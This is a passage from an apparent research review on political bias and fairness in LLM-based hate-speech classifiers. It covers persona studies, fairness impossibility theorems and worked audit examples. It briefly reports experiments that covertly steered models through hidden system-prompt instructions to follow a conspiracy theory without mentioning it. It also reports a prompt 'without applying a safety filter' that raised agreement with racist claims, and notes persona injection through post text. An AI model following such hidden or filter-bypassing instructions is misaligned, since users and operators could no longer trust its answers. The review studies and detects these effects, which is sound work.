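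A model's own political lean, the position it takes when nobody assigns it a persona, is also a separate matter. One way to look for a lean in verdicts is to compare them with the judgments of people from each political camp. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) did this for an earlier generation of moderation software, which matched people of all three political identities about equally well on what was offensive and matched Republicans slightly better on what was not. Such a comparison shows whose judgment a classifier resembles, but not whether its verdicts would change under another prompt or whether it treats attacks on the two parties alike.

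### What extreme personas change

Civelli and colleagues had six open models answer the Political Compass Test in the role of each of 200,000 personas, which were short, machine-written descriptions of people. The test uses 62 statements to place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers kept 400 extreme personas, 100 from each corner of the compass, and had the model classify the same posts or memes in every role.

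The prompt told the model to judge strictly from the persona's perspective, including that person's biases and sensitivity to hateful content, so models whose verdicts changed were following instructions. This makes the experiment a stress test, since a normal moderation prompt would rarely ask for bias. However, some personas were hardly political, which probably weakened the contrast between corners. One libertarian-left example is "a discriminant sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball".

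Personas barely changed accuracy in most models. On 10,000 posts from Hate-Identity, the average accuracy of the three text models with personas was within 1.3 percentage points of their accuracy without them. Accuracy also changed little for two of the three models that classified memes, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

Accuracy also differed little between the corners, but recall and flagging did. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, show the pattern most clearly:

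| Persona's corner | Accuracy | Recall | Share of posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 78.9% | 73.8% | 31.5% |
| Authoritarian left | 78.1% | 79.2% | 34.7% |
| Libertarian right | 78.2% | 80.9% | 35.2% |
| Libertarian left | 77.9% | 83.5% | 36.7% |

These figures imply that, over the 10,000 posts, the libertarian-left personas caught about 210 more hateful posts than the authoritarian-right ones but wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. The gains and losses mostly cancel out, so accuracy differs by only one point.

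In all three text models, the libertarian-right personas had slightly higher recall than the authoritarian-left ones. An auditor who tests only a liberal and a conservative persona could therefore miss a difference that comes from attitudes to authority.

Civelli and colleagues then measured agreement between personas. Pairs from the same corner agreed more than pairs from different corners, in every model and on every dataset. Their figures can be converted into the share of Hate-Identity verdicts that differ between two personas:

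| Model | Libertarian left against authoritarian right | Two libertarian-left personas | Two authoritarian-right personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.7% |

In the smallest model, almost all the disagreement comes from changing the persona at all. Political differences between personas add less than one point there and about four points in the largest model. These numbers fit the researchers' conclusion that ideological groups become more cohesive as models grow, but three models from two families are weak evidence for a general rule.

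The effect was much larger on posts about politics. This test used 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all with the reference label "hateful", and a separate set of 400 personas, half from the far economic left and half from the far right. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.41 between left and right personas and 0.58 between personas on the same side. On Hate-Identity, the figures were 0.84 and 0.88.

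The next table shows recall for Llama 3.1 70B and odds ratios for all three text models. The odds ratios compare left personas with right personas on the same posts, so a value above 1 means that left personas flagged more of them.

| Group attacked | Recall, left personas (70B) | Recall, right personas (70B) | Odds ratio, Llama 70B | Odds ratio, Qwen 32B | Odds ratio, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
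| Liberals | 70% | 51% | 2.19 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Communists | 69% | 55% | 1.78 | 1.63 | 2.47 |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% | 2.23 | 1.74 | 2.12 |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.76 |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.54 |
| Conservatives | 54% | 62% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.77 |

In the 8B model, left personas flagged more attacks than right personas, whichever side was the target. In the two larger models, each side's personas flagged more attacks on their own side than the opposing personas did. The odds ratios make the differences look bigger than they are. For attacks on liberals, the 70B model's odds ratio is 2.19, but its left personas flagged only about 1.4 times as many posts as its right personas.

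The reversal is strong evidence because each odds ratio compares two framings on identical posts, so differences between posts can't explain it. Comparing recall for different targets under one framing gives weaker evidence. The 70B model's right personas flagged 76% of attacks on right-wingers and only 41% of attacks on left-wingers, while its left personas flagged 63% and 61%. But the two sets of posts differ, and the attacks on one group may be cruder.

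The test measured recall but not false positives, because every post was hateful. A right-wing persona that catches more attacks on Republicans might also flag more ordinary criticism of them. Civelli and colleagues also give no results for these posts without a persona, so the experiment doesn't show how the models treat the two sides by default.

### A smaller effect across many prompts

*Navigating the digital spectrum* seems at first to contradict these findings. Debevc, Chatterjee and their colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 13,320 posts from Hate-Identity. They compared six conditions: no persona, a centrist and one persona type for each corner of the compass. In each condition, they sampled 300 prompt configurations that varied the introductory text, the instruction, the length and wording of the persona, and the target group.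 Their sampling covered every option evenly without running every combination.

The researchers measured how much each choice in the prompt shifted the average probability of hate, expressed as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1. Ideology, persona wording and introductory text each had an effect of 0.02 to 0.14, depending on the model. Instruction wording had an effect of 0.06 to 0.10 in seven models and 0.22 in the smallest. A political role therefore generally affected the average about as much as other changes to the prompt.

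Model size and target group clearly affected performance. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over the ten target groups, rose from 0.52 (barely better than guessing) for the smallest Gemma model to about 0.69 for the largest. Averaged over the eight models, the AUC ranged from 0.57 for hate against women to 0.69 for hate against LGBTQ+ people. The researchers call the effects of personas modest by comparison.

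That comparison is loose because one measure is a shift in probability and the other is a difference in ranking. A uniform shift can push posts over a threshold without changing the AUC. Measured in probability, the effects are not obviously smaller than the five-point difference in flagging that Civelli and colleagues found in the same collection. The two studies roughly agree on hate against identity groups.

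The later study's results contrast mainly with Civelli and colleagues' results on political posts, and differences in design could explain most of this. The later study covers ten groups, none of them political, and combines them all when it analyzes persona effects. If a left-wing persona made a model stricter about attacks on liberals and more lenient about attacks on conservatives, the combined average would hardly change. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), an earlier paper by three members of Civelli's team, also found minimal effects when it tested one model on memes that were not specifically political.

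The two studies also used different personas and prompts. Civelli and colleagues picked the few hundred most extreme personas out of 200,000 and used one prompt template for each dataset. Debevc and colleagues used ordinary political labels and descriptions and averaged over many prompt wordings. The second design is better for judging whether a political role matters more than an arbitrary change of wording, while the first is better for finding the worst case.

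Neither experiment let the models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict on hate speech. Pihulski and Kocoń found far stronger separation between personas in large reasoning models than in other models, so both experiments may understate the effect in the reasoning models that operators now use. Safety training might instead weaken the effect, and Selvaganapathy and Nasim examined this possibility by comparing censored with uncensored models.

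The effect of a persona also depends on the task. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the same models labeled 30 debate topics as positive or negative. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian personas lowered average accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, while a centrist persona lowered it by about 3. Thirty topics can give only a rough estimate, but the result suggests that a reassuring finding on one task may not hold on another.

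Civelli and colleagues' worrying result is more relevant to a classifier that handles political posts. The obvious next experiment would combine the designs by testing many sampled prompts on matched posts about opposed parties, including harmless posts as well as hateful ones.

### What political questionnaires add

Much of the research on political bias uses questionnaires instead of classification tasks. A questionnaire is easy to run and can help an auditor check whether a persona works. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Gemma 3 12B's economic score was −2.7 without a persona, +6.9 with a free-market persona and −7.4 with a Marxist one, on a scale from −10 to +10. The authoritarian-left persona was less successful. On average across all models except the smallest, 74% of answers to economic questions moved left as intended, but only 48% of answers to social questions moved in the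 authoritarian direction, where 50% would be chance. An auditor who used that persona and saw no change in verdicts might conclude that the classifier was stable when in fact the persona had failed.

A questionnaire score is a poor measure of a model's politics because it depends so much on how the researcher asks. A model that always picks the first option in the standard order scores +4.4 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian. Changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. In a version where the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, one introduction included an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". That introduction raised average agreement with a claim of racial superiority by 1.3 steps on a four-step scale.

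Debevc and colleagues averaged over four arrangements of the options and their labels to cancel the effect of option order. Random answers then average out to the exact centre of the compass, so a model that guesses can be mistaken for a moderate. Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre because it did not respond meaningfully to the statements. Half of its answers leaned toward the libertarian left, as guessing would produce, compared with about 70% for the 27B model.

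Mild answers can also hide a political lean. When the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a centrist persona, it mostly softened its answers to economic questions without changing sides. Its use of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of those answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* that existing methods don't distinguish a model that refuses to engage with political content from one that gives biased answers. Most political tests force the model to answer on a fixed scale of agreement and don't let it decline. The researchers wrote 105 statements about American politics and trained liberal and conservative versions of two models, GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama, for comparison. Their method first estimates how likely a model is to avoid a question, then estimates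 the political lean of its answers. The ordinary versions often avoided political statements, which led the researchers to question earlier claims that such models are partisan. Both models are now old, but measuring avoidance separately from lean is sensible, and an auditor can do it with any model.

Even a perfect questionnaire could not replace testing a model's verdicts on posts. A questionnaire asks what the model thinks about taxes or punishment, whereas a moderation prompt asks it to apply a policy to a post. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* found that left-leaning and right-leaning models flagged different posts, so political leaning and moderation verdicts can be related, but the strength of the relationship is unknown. Personas that moved questionnaire scores across most of the political compass had only modest effects on hate-speech probabilities,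 and Debevc and colleagues have not yet tested whether a model's questionnaire score predicts which groups are targeted in the abuse it misses.

### Detecting hidden steering

The company that supplies a model could add a political instruction that neither the operator nor the auditor can see. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, propose a way to notice. They adapted a test that other researchers had designed to find out whether someone had copied a confidential system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model. It needs only the model's answers:

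1. Ask the model a set of general questions about a sensitive topic, several times each, and save the answers.
2. Ask the same questions again later.
3. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, average each batch and measure how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, mix the old and new answers, split them at random into two batches and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
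5. Calculate the share of random splits that were at least as dissimilar as the real batches. If it is below 5%, conclude that the model's answers have changed.

Kröger and Barkett simulated steering by adding religious or political instructions to system prompts for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Some instructions told the model to believe a conspiracy theory and let it shape answers without mentioning it, and the questions weren't about the theory. Across all experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed. The Grok results are less general than they look because they all used one altered version of the company's published prompt.

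The test detects change, but it can't show that the change is political. Even a typing error in a system prompt can trigger it. It also can't detect a slant that was already there when the auditor collected the first batch. With a 5% threshold, an auditor who tests a stable model every week should expect two or three false alarms a year.

An auditor could apply the same logic to a classifier's verdicts. The auditor would run the classifier on the same set of matched posts about opposed political groups on two dates and calculate the gap in flagging rates between the groups each time. Randomly swapping each post's two verdicts between the dates would show how much the gap changes by chance. This test would respond directly to a new slant in the verdicts and would not be affected by a typing error that didn't change them.

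Anthropic and OpenAI have also published tests of their models' political even-handedness, again based on written answers. In Anthropic's test, a model gets pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposed political positions, and another model grades whether it answers both equally well. OpenAI's test uses neutral and politically loaded questions on each topic, and the answers are graded for signs of bias, such as covering only one side. These ideas are close to target symmetry and framing stability. But a model that writes equally good essays for both parties could still flag attacks on one of them more often, so a good result doesn't show that a classifier built on that model is even-handed.

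### Whether neutrality is the right goal

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can be fully neutral. A moderate position is still political, a commitment to neutrality favours values such as tolerance, and doing nothing helps whichever side is stronger. Neutrality is also hard to achieve in practice, because developers train models on text and ratings from people with political views, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a biased answer to a particular question.

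Fisher and colleagues also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. It respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and it suits a service that people of all views depend on. But many users prefer a model that shares their opinions, and companies have free-speech rights. Giving both sides equal space can also make poor information seem more credible. Still, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it.

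These arguments are strong against anyone who claims that a moderation policy is neutral. A rule that protects religious groups but not political parties reflects a judgment about which attacks matter, and so does the opposite rule. The arguments are weaker against framing stability and target symmetry, because an auditor can check whether a classifier applies a rule the same way to both parties without deciding whether the rule is neutral. The same problem arises, however, when the auditor decides which posts are comparable, because people on the two sides may disagree about whether two insults are equally bad. Using raters from both sides can make that decision more open, but not neutral.

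Two of the eight approximations treat personas in opposite ways. Under "uniform neutrality", a system gives roughly the same response whatever information it has about the user. Under "reflective neutrality", each user gets responses that match their own outlook. Fisher and colleagues rate the uniform version better for safety and fairness and the reflective version better for user control. Framing stability is a test of uniform neutrality. A service built on reflective neutrality would fail it by design, as would Pihulski and Kocoń's best models. Governments that require neutrality in the AI they buy have to decide which kind they mean.

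There is a reasonable case that a persona chosen by the deployer shouldn't count as a fault. A forum for conservatives or socialists can set its own standards, and its members may want a moderator who shares them. The Americans whom Munzert and colleagues surveyed judged attacks on their own camp more harshly, so a persona that does the same may be a fair imitation of a human moderator. If the forum tells its members about the persona and they can go elsewhere, the change in verdicts is part of the service the forum offers.

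The case is much weaker for a large platform that promises one set of rules to everyone. If a persona changes which party's supporters the classifier protects, the platform has broken that promise, even if no one intended the change. Such changes are probably more often accidental than deliberate. For example, a developer might describe the moderator as a local newspaper editor to set the tone, without expecting this to affect verdicts. If a user can insert a persona through the text of a post, the classifier also has a security problem, whatever the operator thinks about neutrality.

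A persona also has effects the deployer didn't ask for. Someone who wants a stricter moderator could choose a left-wing persona, but with Civelli and colleagues' larger models, the moderator would be stricter about attacks on the left and more lenient about attacks on the right. Writing the desired strictness into the policy, or lowering the threshold, would be more direct. If a deployer keeps the persona, the auditor should test the classifier with and without it and publish the difference for each political target, so that the people it moderates can see what the deployer chose.

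## How the three properties affect one another

Improving one of the three properties can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Some conflicts are mathematical and affect every imperfect classifier. Others come from the prompt or the thresholds, and operators can often avoid them after finding them in an audit.

### Equal precision, unequal errors

Precision, recall, the false positive rate and the base rate are tied together, so any three of them normally determine the fourth. Suppose there are $N$ posts about a group, with a base rate of $p$, and the classifier has recall $r$ and precision $v$. There are $Np$ hateful posts, and the classifier catches $Npr$ of them. If a share $v$ of its flags is right, it makes $(1-v)/v$ wrong flags for every right one, or $Npr(1-v)/v$ in total. Dividing by the $N(1-p)$ acceptable posts gives the false positive rate:

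$$\text{False positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times r$$

This is the identity that Chouldechova presented in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If precision and recall are the same for two groups, only the base rate can still differ on the right-hand side, so the group that attracts more hate has the higher false positive rate. Take 1,000 posts about each of two groups, with precision and recall of 80% for both:

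| | Posts about group A | Posts about group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 320 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 80/600 = 13.3% | 40/800 = 5.0% |

The operator could bring group A's false positive rate down to 5% and keep precision at 80%, but only by letting recall for that group fall to 30%. Then 280 hateful posts about group A would stay online instead of 80. The operator could avoid this tradeoff only if the groups had equal base rates or the classifier never flagged an acceptable post, which would make both false positive rates zero.

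Chouldechova was trying to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that ProPublica had accused of racial bias. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even with equal precision and recall, those base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. COMPAS also had higher recall for Black defendants, which widened the gap.

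The gap directly harms the people who face the higher false positive rate. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a long penalty to everyone rated high-risk and a short one to everyone else. Among people who don't reoffend, the two groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the long and short penalties. In the moderation example, if every wrong flag suspended an author for 30 days, an acceptable post about group A would bring its author an average suspension of 4 days, and one about group B 1.5 days.

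The forced gap is probably much smaller on most platforms, because hate speech is rare. With base rates of 2% and 1%, and the same precision and recall as before, the false positive rates are 0.41% and 0.20%. One is still twice the other, but they differ by only a fifth of a percentage point. On a platform with little hate speech, different base rates can't explain a gap of several points.

### The same conflict in scores

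Changing the threshold doesn't remove the conflict, because a version of it already exists in the scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves this for any score that estimates the probability of a positive label, here the probability that a post is hateful. The paper considers three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score for hateful posts is the same in both groups, and so is the average score for acceptable posts. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judgment as well as software.

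The reason takes only a few lines. Let $f^+$ be the average score of a group's acceptable posts, and let $f^-$ be the average amount by which its hateful posts fall short of 1. The average score of the whole group is then $(1-p)f^+ + p(1-f^-)$. If the scores are calibrated, this average equals the base rate $p$, and rearranging gives:

$$f^- = \frac{1-p}{p}\, f^+$$

A calibrated classifier can have the same errors $f^+$ and $f^-$ for two groups only if the groups have equal base rates or both errors are zero. For example, if 40% of posts in group A and 20% in group B are hateful, and acceptable posts have an average score of 0.10 in both groups, then hateful posts must average 0.85 in group A and 0.60 in group B for the scores to be calibrated.

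Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions, but don't guarantee it. The only score guaranteed to meet them in that case assigns every post the base rate, so the operator can't use it to tell posts apart. A balanced test set has equal base rates by construction, so the conflict can be absent in testing but present on the platform.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet the conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, get the same result from a weaker assumption than calibration, requiring only that each group's average score differ from its base rate by the same amount. A classifier that overestimates the probability of hate by 10 points for everyone can meet that requirement but still can't have equal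 average errors in both groups. The result also holds when the difference is measured as a ratio.

### What an operator can keep

An operator can sometimes keep scores calibrated and equalise one kind of error between groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that takes the group with the smaller error and replaces a random share of its scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, but the method is unattractive because it equalises the errors by making that group's scores less informative.

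In the example, the scores of hateful posts about group A fall short of 1 by 0.15 on average, and those about group B by 0.40. To equalise these figures, the operator would have to give 56% of the posts about group A a score of 0.40, regardless of their content. The acceptable posts about group A would then average 0.27 instead of 0.10, while those about group B would stay at 0.10. Equalising the error on hateful posts would therefore create a gap in the error on acceptable posts, without making the scores for group B any more accurate.

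Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method does better if the operator can't improve the original scores. The operator can instead equalise a weighted sum of the two errors, but equalising two different sums again requires perfect prediction. The researchers tried the method on three datasets. In predictions of who earned more than $50,000, equalising one error between women and men widened the gap in the other. For heart disease, the groups already had similar weighted errors, so little had to change. For COMPAS, the groups couldn't be matched, because that would have required scores worse than the base rate alone. In that case the researchers prefer to collect more or better data about the group with the larger errors, which also seems right for moderation.

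There is more room if the operator asks for calibrated scores but applies the error-rate test only to the final verdicts. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that these two requirements can be compatible. For example, suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% for both groups, with the same base rates of 40% and 20%. It could use just two scores for each group:

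| | Score of flagged posts | Score of cleared posts |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Group B | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Each score matches the share of hateful posts among those given that score, a single threshold of 0.5 produces all the verdicts, and the error rates are equal. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so a flag is correct 91% of the time for group A and 80% for group B. Equalizing error rates also generally reduces accuracy, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. Still, this is probably the most useful positive result for moderation, because an operator can use calibrated scores to route posts to reviewers and judge removals by their error rates.

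Calibrated scores don't guarantee equal precision across groups at a threshold, which matters to an operator who cares more about precision. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers a method that equalises both precision and the share of cleared posts that are hateful. If the scores are slightly off, each can differ between groups by at most twice the largest calibration error. Errors of 0.12 are ordinary for language models and would allow gaps of up to 24 percentage points, although the gaps in the paper's experiments were well below the limit.

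Methods that aim at fairness alone often disturb calibration. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) reports that a correction called FairDream reached equalized odds but widened the calibration gap between women and men. In one case, the gap widened even though the scores for women became better calibrated. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have counted this case as a loss.

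Hiding group membership from a model can do more damage. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested models trained so that their internal representations looked the same for both groups, on data where the base rates had shifted. Scores became overconfident for the group with fewer positive cases and underconfident for the other. The paper measures this with a slope that should be 1 and falls below 1 when scores are too extreme. On one census dataset, the slope for the group with fewer positive cases dropped from 0.96 to 0.06. A gentler version, which matched the groups separately within positive and negative cases, restored the slopes but didn't reduce the difference in average error.

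### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The impossibility results look like bad news only if every one of these conditions matters morally. Hedden disputes this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). The argument is a thought experiment. Each person gets a coin at random, with a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label, uses it as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply:

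| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins and their labels | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and no other method could predict better, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet even with equal base rates, it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden lists, because Room B has more coins that are close to even. It satisfies only calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though violating one may be evidence that something is wrong.

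Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that, without it, a score of 0.7 would be evidence of different things depending on someone's group, and using it would seem to treat people differently because of that group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the related practical point that when the same score carries different risks for two groups, a decision-maker who cares about the outcome has a reason to treat them differently. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness, and objects that people who describe a trade-off assume both sides of it are worth having.

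Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's label is a fact about one person's coin, while real predictions rest on data about other people. Nobody can release a defendant a thousand times to see how often that person reoffends, so an algorithm has to use the records of similar defendants. They argue that this practice, unlike predicting from a coin's label, is open to the moral objection that it fails to treat someone as an individual. Equal error rates might therefore be necessary for predictions of this kind even if they aren't for coins.

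Hedden partly anticipated this. He says the argument also works for any calibrated prediction of reoffending or loan default if people are then assigned to the rooms at random. But random assignment still leaves out what auditors of moderation usually worry about.

Content moderation differs from Hedden's coin example in three ways. The rooms in the example have no influence on the coins in them, whereas a group's name, dialect and history affect both the text of posts about it and the data that developers train on. The outcome of tossing a coin labelled 0.6 is uncertain for everyone, but a post with that score may be clear to someone who knows the slang. Hedden's algorithm is also the best possible one, which is almost never true of a moderation classifier.

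Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes the case for calibration because everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that is reliable for one may be unreliable for another. Suppose 100 posts about Muslims each have a score of 0.80, and 80 of them are hateful. Fifty of the posts are about Muslim women, and 30 of those are hateful, while all of the other 50 are. The numbers could be the same for posts about women. The score is then calibrated for posts about Muslims and for posts about women, but it is 20 percentage points too high for posts about Muslim women.

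Checking more groups helps, but no imperfect classifier can be calibrated for every possible group, because the posts it gets wrong are themselves a group. Lily Hu concludes that a decision-maker can't learn what a score means for one individual from calibration within a few chosen groups. This is a strong objection to calling calibration a guarantee of fair treatment, but a weaker objection to measuring it, since an operator still needs to know how many flags about each group will be wrong. As the paper points out, the same problem affects error rates.

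Other philosophers doubt that calibration is sufficient for fairness, or that it is necessary. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva holds that a weak form of calibration isn't sufficient. This form requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in every group, but not to the risk the score is meant to represent. Eva's own condition, which Stewart and colleagues used, allows average scores to differ between groups only as much as base rates do. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that algorithms shouldn't face a different standard. This argument would allow corrections that reduce differences in false positive rates, even if they make scores less calibrated.

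Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) offer the most helpful proposal for an auditor. They call a decision rule unfair if people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects because of their group. A summary of the theory, *Fair equality of chances*, shows that it can lead to different measures. The principle requires equal error rates if the true label justifies unequal outcomes, and equal precision if the decision justifies them and the true label determines who benefits.

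In moderation, the justification for removing a post is that it breaks the rules. Two authors who have followed the rules therefore have the same claim to keep their posts online, so the principle favours equal error rates for removals. Hedden's argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about predictions, and a decision based on a fair prediction could still be unjust. He mentions different thresholds for different groups as one possible remedy.

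### Different thresholds for different groups

Separate thresholds can equalise an error rate without touching the scores, at the price of treating equal scores differently. Suppose a classifier gives every post one of three calibrated scores:

| Score | Posts about group C | Hateful | Posts about group D | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 200 | 120 |
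| 0.1 | 660 | 66 | 700 | 70 |

With a threshold of 0.7 for everyone, recall is 75% for group C and only 32% for group D. If the operator lowers group D's threshold to 0.5, its recall also rises to 75%. The operator then removes a post with a score of 0.6 if it is about group D but not if it is about group C, although 60% of such posts are hateful in both cases. The false positive rate for group D rises from 1.4% to 12.5%, compared with 4.7% for group C. People in group D see less abuse, but people who write acceptable posts about them have more of those posts removed.

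Equalising both error rates at this level of recall would mean deliberately making the verdicts about group C worse. The operator could flag a random 6% of its lowest-scoring posts and leave a random 10% of the others unflagged, and both rates would then match group D's. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) treats group-specific thresholds and random thresholds as separate moral questions, and the example supports that. Lowering a threshold to protect a neglected group has a plausible justification, but removing harmless posts at random helps nobody.

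### Two prompts with the same accuracy

Differences in base rates can't explain every gap between groups. Suppose an auditor tests a classifier on 1,000 posts about left-wing targets and 1,000 about right-wing targets, with 300 hateful posts in each set. Prompt L describes a left-wing moderator and prompt R a right-wing one.

| | Left targets, prompt L | Right targets, prompt L | Left targets, prompt R | Right targets, prompt R |
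|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 270 | 210 | 210 | 270 |
| Wrong flags | 140 | 80 | 80 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20.0% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 20.0% |

Accuracy is 83% in every column because the classifier makes one extra mistake for every extra hateful post it catches for one side. The combined recall and false positive rates don't show a difference between the prompts either. With each prompt, the classifier flags 700 of the 2,000 posts, catches 80% of the hateful ones and wrongly flags 15.7% of the others.

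Yet recall differs by 20 points between the targets, and which target has the higher recall depends on the prompt. Civelli and colleagues found similar but less symmetrical reversals in two larger models. Because the base rates are equal here, neither impossibility result makes the gap unavoidable, and it comes from the classifier and its prompt.

The table also gives a minimum for how many verdicts change when the operator switches from L to R. For left-wing targets, correct flags fall from 270 to 210 and wrong flags fall from 140 to 80, so at least 60 verdicts on hateful posts and 60 on other posts change. For right-wing targets, both counts rise by the same amounts, which brings the minimum to 240 changed verdicts, or 12% of the total. The true number could be as high as 680, because the two prompts may flag largely different posts. Finding it requires comparing the verdicts post by post.

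An auditor who averages over the prompts will find 80% recall for both targets and no gap. Averaging is reasonable for studying a model in general, but an operator uses one prompt, and the operator's users experience the gap under that prompt.

### Adding a confidence to the example

Now suppose the classifier attaches a confidence of 0.95 to every verdict. It is right 83% of the time, so it is overconfident by 0.12 for both targets and under both prompts. An auditor who compares calibration between the targets will find no difference. Separating flagged from cleared posts gives a less comforting result under prompt L:

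| | Verdicts | Right | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left targets, flagged | 410 | 66% | 0.29 |
| Left targets, cleared | 590 | 95% | 0.00 |
| Right targets, flagged | 290 | 72% | 0.23 |
| Right targets, cleared | 710 | 87% | 0.08 |

The classifier's flags are wrong about a third of the time for left-wing targets and somewhat less often for right-wing ones. The posts it clears are more often hateful when the target is right-wing (90 of 710) than when the target is left-wing (30 of 590). Both differences reverse under prompt R.

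The simplest correction is to lower every confidence to 0.83. This reduces the overall calibration error to zero for both targets and both prompts, but it doesn't change any verdicts, so the 20-point gap in recall remains. Flags are still overconfident by 17 points for one target and 11 for the other.

A better correction gives each row of the table its own confidence. Recall still doesn't change, but the operator can now use the confidences to choose which verdicts to review. If every verdict with confidence below 0.90 goes to reviewers who never make a mistake, they will check every flagged post, plus the cleared posts about right-wing targets, for a total of 1,410 of the 2,000 posts. Recall for right-wing targets then rises to 100%, so the gap halves and changes direction. Recall for left-wing targets stays at 90% because the 30 missed posts are among the verdicts that the operator accepts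 unchecked.

So calibration can help with fairness if the classifier is less confident where it makes more mistakes. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues that unequal calibration is itself a fairness violation, and that sending doubtful cases to people is unfair if it works only for posts that mention no group. When the classifier is at least as confident in its extra mistakes, as it was when it missed abuse of women in Wang and Song's tests, human review does not close the gap between groups. Researchers who used such a classifier to count abuse would also underestimate how much of it targets women.

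The correction depends on the prompt as well. If the operator fits it under prompt L and then switches to prompt R, the confidence in flags about left-wing targets will be about 7 points too low, and the confidence in cleared posts about 8 points too high. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which adjusts the outputs of closed language models to meet fairness criteria, also warns that the models' raw predictions can depend on the wording of the prompt. Thresholds depend on the prompt too. If the operator lowers the threshold for attacks on the right to close the gap under prompt L, the opposite gap under prompt R will widen. It therefore makes sense to settle the prompt before fitting the thresholds and the confidence correction.

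### Good results from a bad classifier

The classifier that never flags anything would leave all 600 hateful posts online, but it is still perfectly consistent. In the two-prompt example, it would also be calibrated for both targets if it reported a confidence of 0.70.

Less extreme changes have a milder version of the same effect, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if recall has not also fallen sharply. If an operator using prompt L discarded half of the flags at random, recall would fall to 45% for left-wing targets and 35% for right-wing ones. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 10, but both groups would be less protected.

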